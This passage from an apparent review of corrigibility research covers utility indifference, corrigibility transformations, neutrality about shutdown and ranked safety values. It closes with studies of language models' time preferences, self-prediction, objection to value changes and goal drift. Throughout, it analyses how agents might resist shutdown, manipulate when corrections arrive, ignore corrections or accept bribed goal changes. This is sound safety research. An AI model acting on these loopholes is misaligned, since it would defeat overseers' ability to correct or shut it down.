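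Much of the work on designing such an agent goes back to *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. They wanted an agent that shuts down when people press a button, and does nothing to stop them or make them press it. Any agents it builds should also accept shutdown, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

### Compensating the agent for a correction

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong suggested compensating an agent for whatever a correction would cost it, so that it has no reason to avoid one. Soares and colleagues analysed this idea, which researchers call utility indifference. Let U be the score that the agent's present goal gives to what happens, V the score that its new goal would give, and a the agent's action today. The agent maximises the expected value of

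U, if no correction comes

V + θ(a), if a correction comes

where θ is the compensating term:

θ(a) = E[U, given a and no correction] − E[V, given a and a correction]

Suppose the agent expects a score of 3 by its new goal after a correction, with or without the jig. If it builds the jig, θ is 10 − 3 = 7, so it expects 10 whether or not a correction comes. If it doesn't, θ is 5 − 3 = 2, and it expects 5 either way. The probability of correction therefore doesn't affect its choice. The agent won't give up 1 table to cut itself off from correction, because that would only lower its score from 10 to 9. But it does build the jig, though it knows it will probably never use it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that agents like Armstrong's invest for the long term even when shutdown is very likely to come first. They also have no reason to preserve their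 ability to respond to a shutdown command. If repairing the button meant making one fewer table, the workshop agent would leave it broken.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes two more problems. First, the compensation depends on what the agent believes it would have achieved, so an agent that could convince itself it was about to make a thousand tables would collect a thousand tables' worth of compensation when corrected. Second, the proposal does not make the agent build successors that accept correction.

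Soares and colleagues also found that the agent may "manage the news" by influencing which days corrections fall on, even though it is indifferent to how likely they are. Suppose tomorrow's order will be for either 10 tables or 2, with equal probability, and that a correction is equally likely in both cases. The agent expects a score of 6. If it can build a robot that presses the correction button whenever the small order arrives, then a day without a correction must have the large order. The agent would then expect 10, so it would give up as many as 4 tables to have the robot.

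The stranger who offered 1 unit to install a new goal could get this agent to accept if the compensation also covered his change. The agent would count his payment plus the 100 units it would have produced under its old goal. If the compensation covered only the developers' changes, the agent would refuse his offer.

### Treating a correction as evidence

The workshop agent could instead have a goal that never changes, such as making whatever its developers want, and treat a correction as evidence of what they want. Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs. Both use what Armstrong and his co-authors call uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions cannot change, on average, what it expects to learn about its goal. The assistant that asked a person whether she wanted A or B was in the same position.

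In direct learning, the agent maximises the expected sum over time of

R(S_t; Θ\*)

where S_t is again the state of the world and Θ\* is the reward function that the user intends. The agent never sees Θ\*. It starts with a probability for each possible Θ\* and updates these probabilities on data from the user. To do so, it needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each message she might send for each thing she might want.

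Everitt and colleagues make the same three assumptions about the user's data as they did about the reward function. The agent's only possible reason to influence the data is then to make them more informative. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to her as soon as it can, instead of just passing her on its way.

The direct learner can also handle the jig. If it is 90 percent sure that its developers will want bowls tomorrow, it values the jig at 1 table and keeps its 5. It might also set aside some timber for bowls. Everitt and colleagues suggest that planning for several possible goals may make an agent more careful about side effects. (If the correction would instead show that the developers had never wanted tables, today's 5 tables would be worth only 0.5 on average, and the jig would be the better choice. Asking the developers first would be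 better still.)

An agent that is eager to learn may do so in unwelcome ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user. It may also ignore corrections. Suppose the workshop agent thinks that its developers have a 90 percent chance of telling it to make bowls, whatever they really want. It forecasts the message correctly but will learn nothing from it. If it is 80 percent confident that they want tables, it values the jig at 8, builds it, and goes on making tables after they have told it to stop, so the correction fails even though the agent hasn't tried to block it.

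Everitt and colleagues reply that ignoring an update is no problem if the update is wrong. But they accept that the agent may misjudge an update if its likelihood function is wrong. The agent can't learn this function from experience, because it never observes Θ\*, so the designers must supply it. One suggestion is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally to get what she wants. That kind of assumption could lead an observer to think Alice had wanted a donut all along. It also fails to describe data that the agent has corrupted.

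Hudson makes a more basic objection to a related model, the off-switch game, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what a person wants. This works only if the agent is already trying to serve that person's goals, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

Everitt and colleagues' other design doesn't need a likelihood function. The agent maximises the expected sum of

R(S_t; Θ̃_t)

where Θ̃_t is the reward function that would have been in place at time t if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy from the start. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how she makes corrections, it can work out that she would have set it to collect diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Avoiding her would gain it nothing, since that wouldn't change what she would have done. The agent can learn to make these predictions if her corrections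 follow stable patterns that would be the same under the safe policy.

This counterfactual learner turns down the jig if the developers would probably have switched its goal to bowls under the safe policy too. But suppose the safe policy is to stand idle, and the developers want to switch the goal only because customers complain that the agent's tables wobble. If the agent had stood idle, there would have been no tables to complain about, so it expects that its goal would still have been tables. It therefore builds the jig and ignores the correction. This gap is serious because developers often correct a system in response to something it has done.

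To deal with ignored updates, Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. If it starts ignoring corrections it should accept, the user can replace that process with one that adopts whatever reward function she installs, and the agent will have no reason to stop her. But a stranger can exploit the same indifference. If he could only feed the agent false data, it might take his 1 unit and then disregard the goal he gave it, as it would disregard any source it didn't trust. If it also ignores changes to its learning process, he can pay it 1 unit to let him rig that process.

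### Giving the agent a veto and a reason not to use it

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns an ordinary goal into one that gives the agent no reason to avoid updates. The designers start by giving the agent a real power to refuse updates at no cost, which it can use or leave unused each time it acts. They then reward each action according to a forecast of how well the agent would do by its original goal, G, if it took that action and refused updates. They add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts updates:

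R_C = Q_G(action, refusing updates) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts updates, 0 if it refuses)

Q_G is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal, with later rewards discounted. The transformed agent picks the action with the highest immediate R_C, because the forecast already includes future rewards.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it doesn't, disconnecting itself reduces that value by 1, and δ is 2.

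| Choice | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Disconnect and refuse updates | 99 | 99 |
| Disconnect and accept updates | 99 | 101 |
| Work and accept updates | 10 | 102 |

The agent can refuse an update for free, so it has no reason to pay for a disconnection, and the bonus gives it a reason not to refuse. It earns the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. Because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, it can't gain by corrupting its own beliefs, whereas a utility-indifferent agent could.

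Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include preventing updates as an end in itself. Until the first update signal, the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an untransformed one does. This comparison assumes that the world responds to both agents the same way, although Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.

The transformed workshop agent still builds the jig. The jig would yield 10 tables if the agent refused updates, so building it scores higher than keeping the 5. The agent then accepts the update that makes the jig useless. Under Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible only if the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were certain to persist. An agent with a permanent goal would build the jig, so a corrigible agent must build it too. This doesn't contradict the proof about performance, which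 covers only the time before an update.

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grids. In the first, agents had to cross a square that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90 percent of the time. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 to 92 percent of training runs, depending on the layout, while no other method reached 10 percent. In the second grid, agents earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents accepted about 5 percent of updates and transformed agents about 98 percent.

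Another group of agents in the fruit grid couldn't refuse updates. They learned to avoid the supervised fruit. On average they picked 0.33 pieces of it, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agents, and they also picked less ripe fruit. Denying an agent a veto can therefore give it a reason to avoid the people who would correct it. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for being open to correction worked almost as well as the transformation, but it worked less well where fruit was scarce.

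The designers must decide which channels count as legitimate, since the agent can still resist changes made through any other. It would refuse the stranger's offer to install a new goal by an unauthorised route, because its veto doesn't cover that change and its forecast includes the loss. If he had stolen the developers' credentials, though, it would accept his goal without payment. The transformation also doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so the developers must ensure that it would lose something by disrupting their channels.

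Hudson extends the veto to every agent that the first one creates, and to every agent those create in turn. Updating an agent then requires approval from that agent and all its predecessors. A penalty also removes any incentive to build agents that don't pass on corrigibility. Hudson proves that this works if the designers know which actions create such agents, but says that defining those actions in practice needs more research. He also accepts that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, and he has not yet tested the method on language models.

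### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

Thornley's agent accepts shutdown because it doesn't care how long it runs. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, whose length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences here are defined only by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. To train this behaviour, developers can reduce the agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length, while hiding from it which lengths it chose before.

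Lacking a preference in this way differs from valuing two things equally. One more table would break an exact tie, but this agent keeps choosing at random no matter how many tables are added to one side. That could make it exploitable. Suppose it prefers a short life with 5 tables to a short life with 4. A trader could get it to swap the short life with 5 tables for some long life, and then swap that for the short life with 4, because it has no preference at either step. Thornley's answer is McClennen's resolute choice, in which an agent that has given up the 5 tables can stick to a plan of never accepting the 4. Philosophers dispute whether that is rational, but Thornley's proposal only requires that developers can train an agent to do it.

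In practice, a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its options leaves every length possible. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For instance, someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the owner to rig it. Together, these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. If one option is better than another for some lengths and at least as good for all the rest, the agent chooses it, however that choice changes the odds of each length.

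In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and then has a 10 percent chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but raises its chance of survival to 90 percent. Resisting yields more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. But allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the agent's life is short (1 instead of 0) or long (3 instead of 2), so the neutral agent allows it. The same argument applies whenever resistance uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always.

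Neutrality doesn't settle the choice about the jig, which is better for a long life and worse for a short one. For such cases Thornley proves a stronger result, Neutrality+, using some further conditions that resemble the standard axioms of decision theory. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_i(X) > Σ u_i(Y)

The sum runs over all possible lengths of the agent's life, and u_i(X) is the expected utility of X if that length is i. Unlike an ordinary agent, this one doesn't multiply each term by the probability of that length.

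Suppose the developers correct the workshop agent by shutting it down and retraining it. If they shut it down before it can use the jig, keeping the tables yields 5 and building the jig yields 0. If they shut it down later, keeping the tables still yields 5, but building the jig yields 10. Each option totals 10 across the two cases, so the rule gives a tie. Thornley allows developers to break such ties in advance by training the agent to give more weight to some shutdown times than others. With 90 percent of the weight on early shutdown, keeping the tables scores 5 and building the jig scores 1, so the agent correctly keeps the tables. With only 10 percent on early shutdown, the jig scores 9 and the agent builds it.

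Thornley argues that his agents have an advantage over Armstrong's because they don't have to act as if shutdown will never come. But his agents use whatever weights they learned in training, so a warning that they will very likely be shut down tomorrow won't change their choices, even if they believe it.

Hudson objects that very unlikely events can dominate a neutral agent's choices, so that it performs badly or resists correction. In one of Thornley's own cases, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it avoids shutdown. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent, so it reduces average earnings from $100 to $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it $1 better off whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that developers can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law as often as needed, so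 they have to get only its neutrality right the first time.

An agent might also resist shutdown if surviving would be evidence that it is powerful and will therefore achieve a great deal afterwards. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail. This makes dangerous resistance less likely, but doesn't prove that the agent will never resist.

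Neutral agents can also manage the news. In one example, an agent builds a robot that will prevent shutdown if the agent's prospects turn out good. This raises the agent's expected earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and doesn't change them in a short one. Thornley answers that the agent must bind itself or the robot in advance, at some cost, because the agent will have no reason to resist shutdown once it learns its prospects.

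Thornley's results concern shutdown, not changes to an agent's goal. Neutral agents will give something up to avoid other harms, such as a car accident, because an accident doesn't change when the shutdown signal arrives. A change of goal without a shutdown signal is much like an accident by the agent's present preferences, so the agent might resist that too. The safe procedure would be to shut the agent down before changing its goal. Thornley notes that other researchers have suggested using similar gaps in preference wherever designers want an agent not to favour one situation over another, which might include the situations before and after a correction.

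If a neutral agent builds exact copies of itself, the copies will be neutral too. Other successors might not be, but Thornley expects that training them would be hard for the agent and easy for people to notice.

### Ranking deference above the task

Instead of making an agent indifferent to correction, designers could reward it for deferring to people. Early in 2026 Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposed an agent with five values. In the basic version, the agent can do a task at once, wait for a person's permission, or switch itself off. It scores each possible outcome by

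α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

- U₁, deference, is 1 if the agent waits for permission and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
- U₂, access to the off switch, falls below 0 if the agent changes the chance that the switch works.
- U₃, truthfulness, is 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, falls below 0, to as low as −1, as the agent's action makes more difference to a list of other things, compared with doing nothing.
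- U₅ is the value of the task, between −B and B.

Each weight α must be larger than the next, and some must exceed others by set margins. For deference, the requirement is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Suppose B is 10 and any irreversible action lowers U₄ by at least 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet all of Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without permission loses 2 × 73 = 146 points for deference. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so it waits. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this one-round game waits for permission, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and pursues its task within those limits.

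Nayebi also proves that no ordinary reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment that has a shutdown action, a way to rewrite the rewards, and disasters that the reward function scores positively. His five values still add up to one number, so the protection depends on what each value rewards and how heavily it is weighted.

Thornley argues against relying on training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying her. The same problem affects Nayebi's agent, which needs reliable measures of truth and impact. Nayebi responds by proving that small errors in learning the values or in planning cause only a small chance of failure. With the weights above, a combined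 error of 0.01 gives at most about a 3 percent chance of failure. Keeping the error that small is demanding, since the total score can vary by more than 300 points. Larger weights would widen the safety margins but also magnify errors in the values they multiply.

The workshop agent would ask before building the jig, so a developer who knew about the coming change could say no. The agent's safety depends on the developer paying attention. Nayebi shows that an agent can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. His proof that the workshop agent benefits people assumes that they stop it whenever they expect harm.

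The design mainly addresses shutdown, and changes to the agent's values are less straightforward. The caution list includes whether those values stay the same. If the developers would probably change them anyway, the agent loses points for blocking the change, because blocking it affects the outcome. But the agent also loses points for inviting a change that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which could discourage it from reporting a fault in its own values.

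Nayebi extends his guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, and puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. If an attacker has altered the agent, no general method can determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility, though people can check its behaviour over a limited period.

### Which agents turn down the jig?

In the table, an asterisk marks an answer that follows from a design's formula but that its authors don't give. "Unsettled" means that neither the formula nor the authors settle the question.

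| Design | Predicts correction? | Resists it? | Prepares by turning down the jig? | Can be paid to accept a harmful change? | Successors accept correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, but may corrupt its own beliefs | No, but may influence when it comes | No | Yes, if the compensation covers the change\* | No guarantee |
| Direct learning | Yes, if it understands the user | No, but may ignore it | Yes, if it trusts the correction\* | Yes, if it ignores changes to how it learns\* | Unsettled |
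| Counterfactual reward function | Only what would happen under the safe policy | No, but may ignore it | Yes, if the correction would come under the safe policy\* | Yes, if it ignores changes to how it learns\* | Unsettled |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | No, if it comes through a legitimate channel | No\* | Only through a legitimate channel\* | Yes, in the extended version |
| Neutrality+ | Yes | Rarely resists shutdown; other changes unsettled | Depends on weights set in training\* | Yes for early shutdown\*; unsettled for a new goal | Exact copies do |
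| Ranked values | Unsettled | No, apart from errors | Asks first\*; what it would propose is unsettled | Not without a person's permission\* | Yes, with a limited chance of failure |

Hudson's definition of corrigibility explains why accepting correction and preparing for it are hard to combine. If an agent must act the same way whether or not a correction is coming, it can't use a coming correction as a reason to turn down the jig. The utility-indifferent agent and Hudson's transformed agent both ignore the chance of correction when making decisions, which removes their motive to resist but also leads them to build the jig. The two learners can take that chance into account because they judge the jig by what their developers want, which is also their reason for accepting the correction. But they must then decide for themselves which corrections count.

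Developers could adjust the costs an indifferent agent faces to account for the chance that they will correct it. If they have a 90 percent chance of correcting it tomorrow, they could charge it ten times the real cost of anything that will be useful only if they don't. The jig would then cost 50 tables, and an agent that expected 10 tables from it would turn it down. But the developers would have to spot each such investment before the agent made it, and revise the price whenever their plans changed.

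## Do language models have stable time preferences, and can they predict themselves?

The agents in the last two sections were formulas or small programs, so their designers could look up the agents' preferences and predictions of their own behavior. Nobody can do that with a language model, the AI system behind chatbots, which learns mostly by predicting human text. Researchers have to give it choices and see which ones it picks.

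To show that a language model is naive in the strict sense, researchers would need to measure its current preference and its forecast of its later preference, then find that the later preference differs from the forecast. In the ticket example, the model would prefer the 15 on day 0, predict that it will still prefer it on day 1, and then take the 10. A model that predicted it would take the 10 but then waited for the 15 would be wrong about itself without being naive. If a model's choices depend on incidental details of the question, it may have no later preference to forecast.

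### A thousand dollars now

Most of the work so far concerns models' time preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 at ten months, for example, money in ten months has half the weight of money now. The weights at different delays make up a discount curve, which they compared with the best-fitting exponential and hyperbolic curves.

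The hyperbolic and exponential curves soon diverge. A model that requires $2,000 to wait ten months would require $7,000 to wait 60 months if it discounts hyperbolically, and $64,000, over twice the largest offer, if it discounts exponentially.

The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fit an exponential one poorly. Mazeika and colleagues measured fit by mean absolute error, the average distance between the curve and the weights implied by the model's answers. They plot the errors but don't list them. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have smaller errors for the hyperbolic curve and larger ones for the exponential curve. This trend covers only models from 2023 and 2024 whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the rest.

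Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the long-term future. A hyperbolic curve would also normally make a model time-inconsistent.

But that would be true only if the model applied the same curve again from each new date. If it instead kept the weights it first gave to particular dates, it would be time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition, whatever the shape of the curve. One option in the experiment was always immediate, so we can't tell from the answers which GPT-4o would do.

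### Patient on one test, impatient on another

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. For each choice, the two sums are worth the same at some value of k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. For $31 today or $85 in a week, that value is about 0.25 per day, so anyone who discounts less steeply should wait.

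On this questionnaire, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models from Alibaba, had k values of 0.0025 and 0.0016. Claude and Gemini also had a k of 0.0016. The human comparison group had a k of 0.013, so the models looked several times more patient than people. Even so, a k of 0.0016 makes $1,000 today worth as much as about $1,600 in a year, which is far more than a bank would pay in interest.

The researchers then varied the delayed sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the Qwen models switched from "now" to "later". In some runs they told the models to answer as a heroin user, and in some runs they told them to write out their reasoning first.

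| Model and instructions | k from the questionnaire | Questions with a switching point, of 27 | Median k at the switch | Mean k at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, plain | 0.0025 | 26 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| 4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| 4B, plain, with reasoning | – | 10 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| 4B, heroin user, with reasoning | – | 3 | 0.117 | 0.226 |
| 8B, plain | 0.0016 | 8 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
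| 8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| 8B, plain, with reasoning | – | 12 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| 8B, heroin user, with reasoning | – | 13 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

The plain 4B model was about a fifth as impatient as the human group on the questionnaire, but nearly six times as impatient by the mean of its switching points in the search. The human group didn't take the search test, so people might also have looked less patient on it. The heroin persona made the 8B model more impatient on the questionnaire but much more patient by the median in the search.

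Written reasoning didn't make the choices more sensible. The 4B model with reasoning cited inflation when it chose $31 today over $85 in a week, and it still took the $31 over $620. That choice implies a k above 2.7 per day, at which money loses half its value in about nine hours. Playing a heroin user, the model took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, even though it gave nearly the same reasons for taking the money today in both cases. The 8B model, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, because the delay might help with impulse control. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, apparently because it was playing a patient in recovery.

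These results on personas, reasoning and switching points come from two small models in one family, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues don't claim they hold for other models. Claude and Gemini took only the questionnaire.

A separate test of 30 models concerned deadlines rather than discounting. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts said the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the $20,000 would come in time. With these deadlines, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the $20,000. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, chose it about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first.

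Without a deadline, some of the larger models were unstable too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment almost every time when it was listed second, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7's choice barely depended on the order.

Mazeika and colleagues argued that models use "always pick A" to express indifference. Their evidence was that counting such answers as ties makes the models' other choices easier to predict. Indifference can't fully explain the order effect here. The ten-year payment was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000, and a model that is exactly indifferent at one of these sums should have a clear preference at the other two. Yet the order decided about four fifths of the choices. A lack of preference that persists when the sum changes, like the one Thornley wants to train into agents, would fit better, and so would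 having no settled view about the two dates.

### Are these the model's own preferences?

Choices between payment dates are a doubtful measure of impatience even in people, because people can borrow and save. They are more doubtful for a language model, which has nothing to spend money on. Its answers might reflect only what people tend to write about money, or how the researcher worded the question.

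The first possibility would explain the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. The text that models learn from contains many impatient people and many descriptions of hyperbolic discounting, and a larger model may simply imitate them better. The heroin persona raised k on the questionnaire by a factor of about 1.6, not far from the factor of two between real patients and the comparison group, which suggests that the models were drawing on text about such people.

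But a preference learned from human text can still be a preference. People also learn patience from others, as Strotz thought. It matters more whether the model acts on the time preferences it states. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that stated preferences carry over to other settings. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. But the models only answered in words, and the questions didn't involve delays.

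The evidence on whether wording changes models' preferences is mixed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, under different labels, and after long extracts of unrelated software code. These checks covered outcomes such as receiving a kayak, not the delayed payments. A model could also rank most outcomes the same way but be more impatient under one wording than another. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes choices involving smaller sums, where a model should be more likely to wait when the extra money is greater and less likely when the delay is longer. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern.

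The objection is therefore strong against the Qwen results, which changed with the role and the method of asking. It is weaker against GPT-4o's curve, which was regular, though a regular curve could still be a good imitation.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving a model choices that affect its own later work, such as whether to spend effort now to save effort later. They would have to distinguish impatience from a failure to think ahead, since both lead the model to take the early reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method for this, which fits a discount factor to a model's choices while allowing for limited planning, occasional lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

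### Objecting to a change without predicting it

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models object to having their values changed. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked, described a future in which its preference had reversed, and measured how much it liked that future compared with other outcomes. They counted a reversal as more severe the more the model currently values one outcome over the other.

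Their corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of a preference reversal and how much the model likes it. A low score means the model especially dislikes reversals of its strongest preferences. Larger models scored lower, so they were less willing to accept big changes to their values.

Part of this trend may come from small models giving noisier answers. A model that answered at random would have a correlation near zero, and a model that understood the questions better could have a lower correlation without being more attached to its values. Mazeika and colleagues stress that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes.

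The test doesn't measure foresight either, because the question tells the model how its preferences will change. A TI-considering agent has to make that prediction itself and then use it when choosing what to do. The larger models' answers suggest only that these models might judge a change by their present values once they knew about it.

### What can a model predict about its own behaviour?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. Its nine tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, breaking rules and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. In one test, a model answered exam questions correctly and a user then insisted that its answers were wrong. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject and asked it to predict those rates.

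The researchers scored the predictions mainly by correlation. A score of 1 means that predicted and actual rates rose and fell together perfectly across situations, and 0 means that they were unrelated. The study covered nine models, including three recent leading ones, which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
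|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, after seeing the exact questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

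Models made better predictions when given more information, but they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A different model given the same record of a model's behaviour predicted that behaviour better than the model itself did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, learned from text, rather than knowledge of their own tendencies.

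On tests where a high rate was harmful, however, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. People make a similar mistake when they foresee other people's present bias but not their own.

The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not clearly predict themselves better than the smaller ones. The estimated improvement in correlation was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so the study may have been too small to detect a real improvement. None of the nine tests involved choosing between rewards at different times, and a model that is poor at predicting whether it will give in to an argument could still be good at predicting whether it will wait for money.

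### Training a model to predict itself

Developers might try to improve a model's forecasts of its own behaviour by training it on records of that behaviour. But the same network produces both the forecasts and the behaviour. Suppose a model says yes to 60 questions out of 100, and its developers train it to predict 60. If the training also makes it say yes more often, it may now do so 70 times, and the forecast of 60 will be wrong. Training it again to predict 70 could change its behaviour again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem because the process would end only when a round of training left the behaviour unchanged.

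The researchers gave four models one round of training to predict a bias towards the word "yes", measured by how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. They then measured each model's bias again and compared its forecasts with both the old and the new behaviour, using kinds of question they had kept out of training.

| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in the bias |
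|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their current behaviour. Scoring them against records of their old behaviour would have overstated Qwen's self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. But Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, so Qwen is the clearer example of that problem. Only measuring the changed model can show whether its forecasts fit its current behaviour.

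Training can also make a model easier to predict without teaching it anything about itself. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. But Llama had also begun to behave more like other models, and adjusting for this removes over half of the rise.

The improvements didn't generalize far. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama to predict features of its next response, such as its second word. Its accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent, but it barely improved at predicting how it tends to behave across many situations. A model might therefore learn to predict its answer to one question about money without learning how impatient it generally is.

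### Measuring the missing forecast

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked models to predict their own later choices between dated rewards. Blandfort and Pawar asked models for forecasts, but not of these choices. These studies therefore can't show whether any model is naive about its time preferences.

Researchers could measure this without retraining a model, which would avoid the fixed-point problem. They could tell the model that today is day 0, ask it to choose between 10 units on day 1 and 15 on day 2, and then ask what it would choose if offered the same options on day 1. In a new conversation, they could tell it that today is day 1 and let it choose. Both conversations use the same network, so if only the date differs, the date must cause any consistent change in its choices.

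They would need to repeat this many times, with the options in both orders and in several wordings. Suppose the model picks the 15 in 80 percent of the day 0 conversations but 30 percent of the day 1 conversations. The model is naive if it predicts 80 percent for day 1, sophisticated if it predicts 30 percent, and partially naive if it predicts 60 percent. Asking it the same question about AI agents in general would help show whether its forecast came from knowledge of itself. This design would miss changes that build up over a long task, because each conversation starts afresh.

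The trader could still exploit a model that forecast correctly, because an agent can know how it will change and ignore that when it chooses. The researchers would also have to offer the model the two ticket swaps, each for a small fee, and see whether it paid for both.

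## Do language-model agents keep the goals and promises they start with?

The ticket-holder's preference reverses between day 0 and day 1, while its circumstances stay the same. A language model working on a long task is in almost the opposite position, because the network that produces its choices normally stays fixed while the text it reads before each choice, called its context, keeps growing. The context opens with a system prompt, in which the operator sets the goal and the rules, and then fills up with messages, results and the agent's own earlier replies. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's behaviour gradually departing from the goal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists goal drift among the ways agents fail at long tasks.

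A network can reverse its choices even when its weights don't change, just as a present-biased agent can while applying the same formula every day. Researchers can test whether an agent has really taken on a new goal by changing the context and seeing whether the old behaviour returns.

### Trading for the wrong goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt to instruct the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals called for different stocks. Over 30 quarters, they showed the agent news stories and emails that promoted the other goal without ordering it to switch. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure, so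 a fall from 80 percent to 60 percent counts as 0.2.

Agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger system prompt that described the goal as the agent's only one nearly eliminated the drift.

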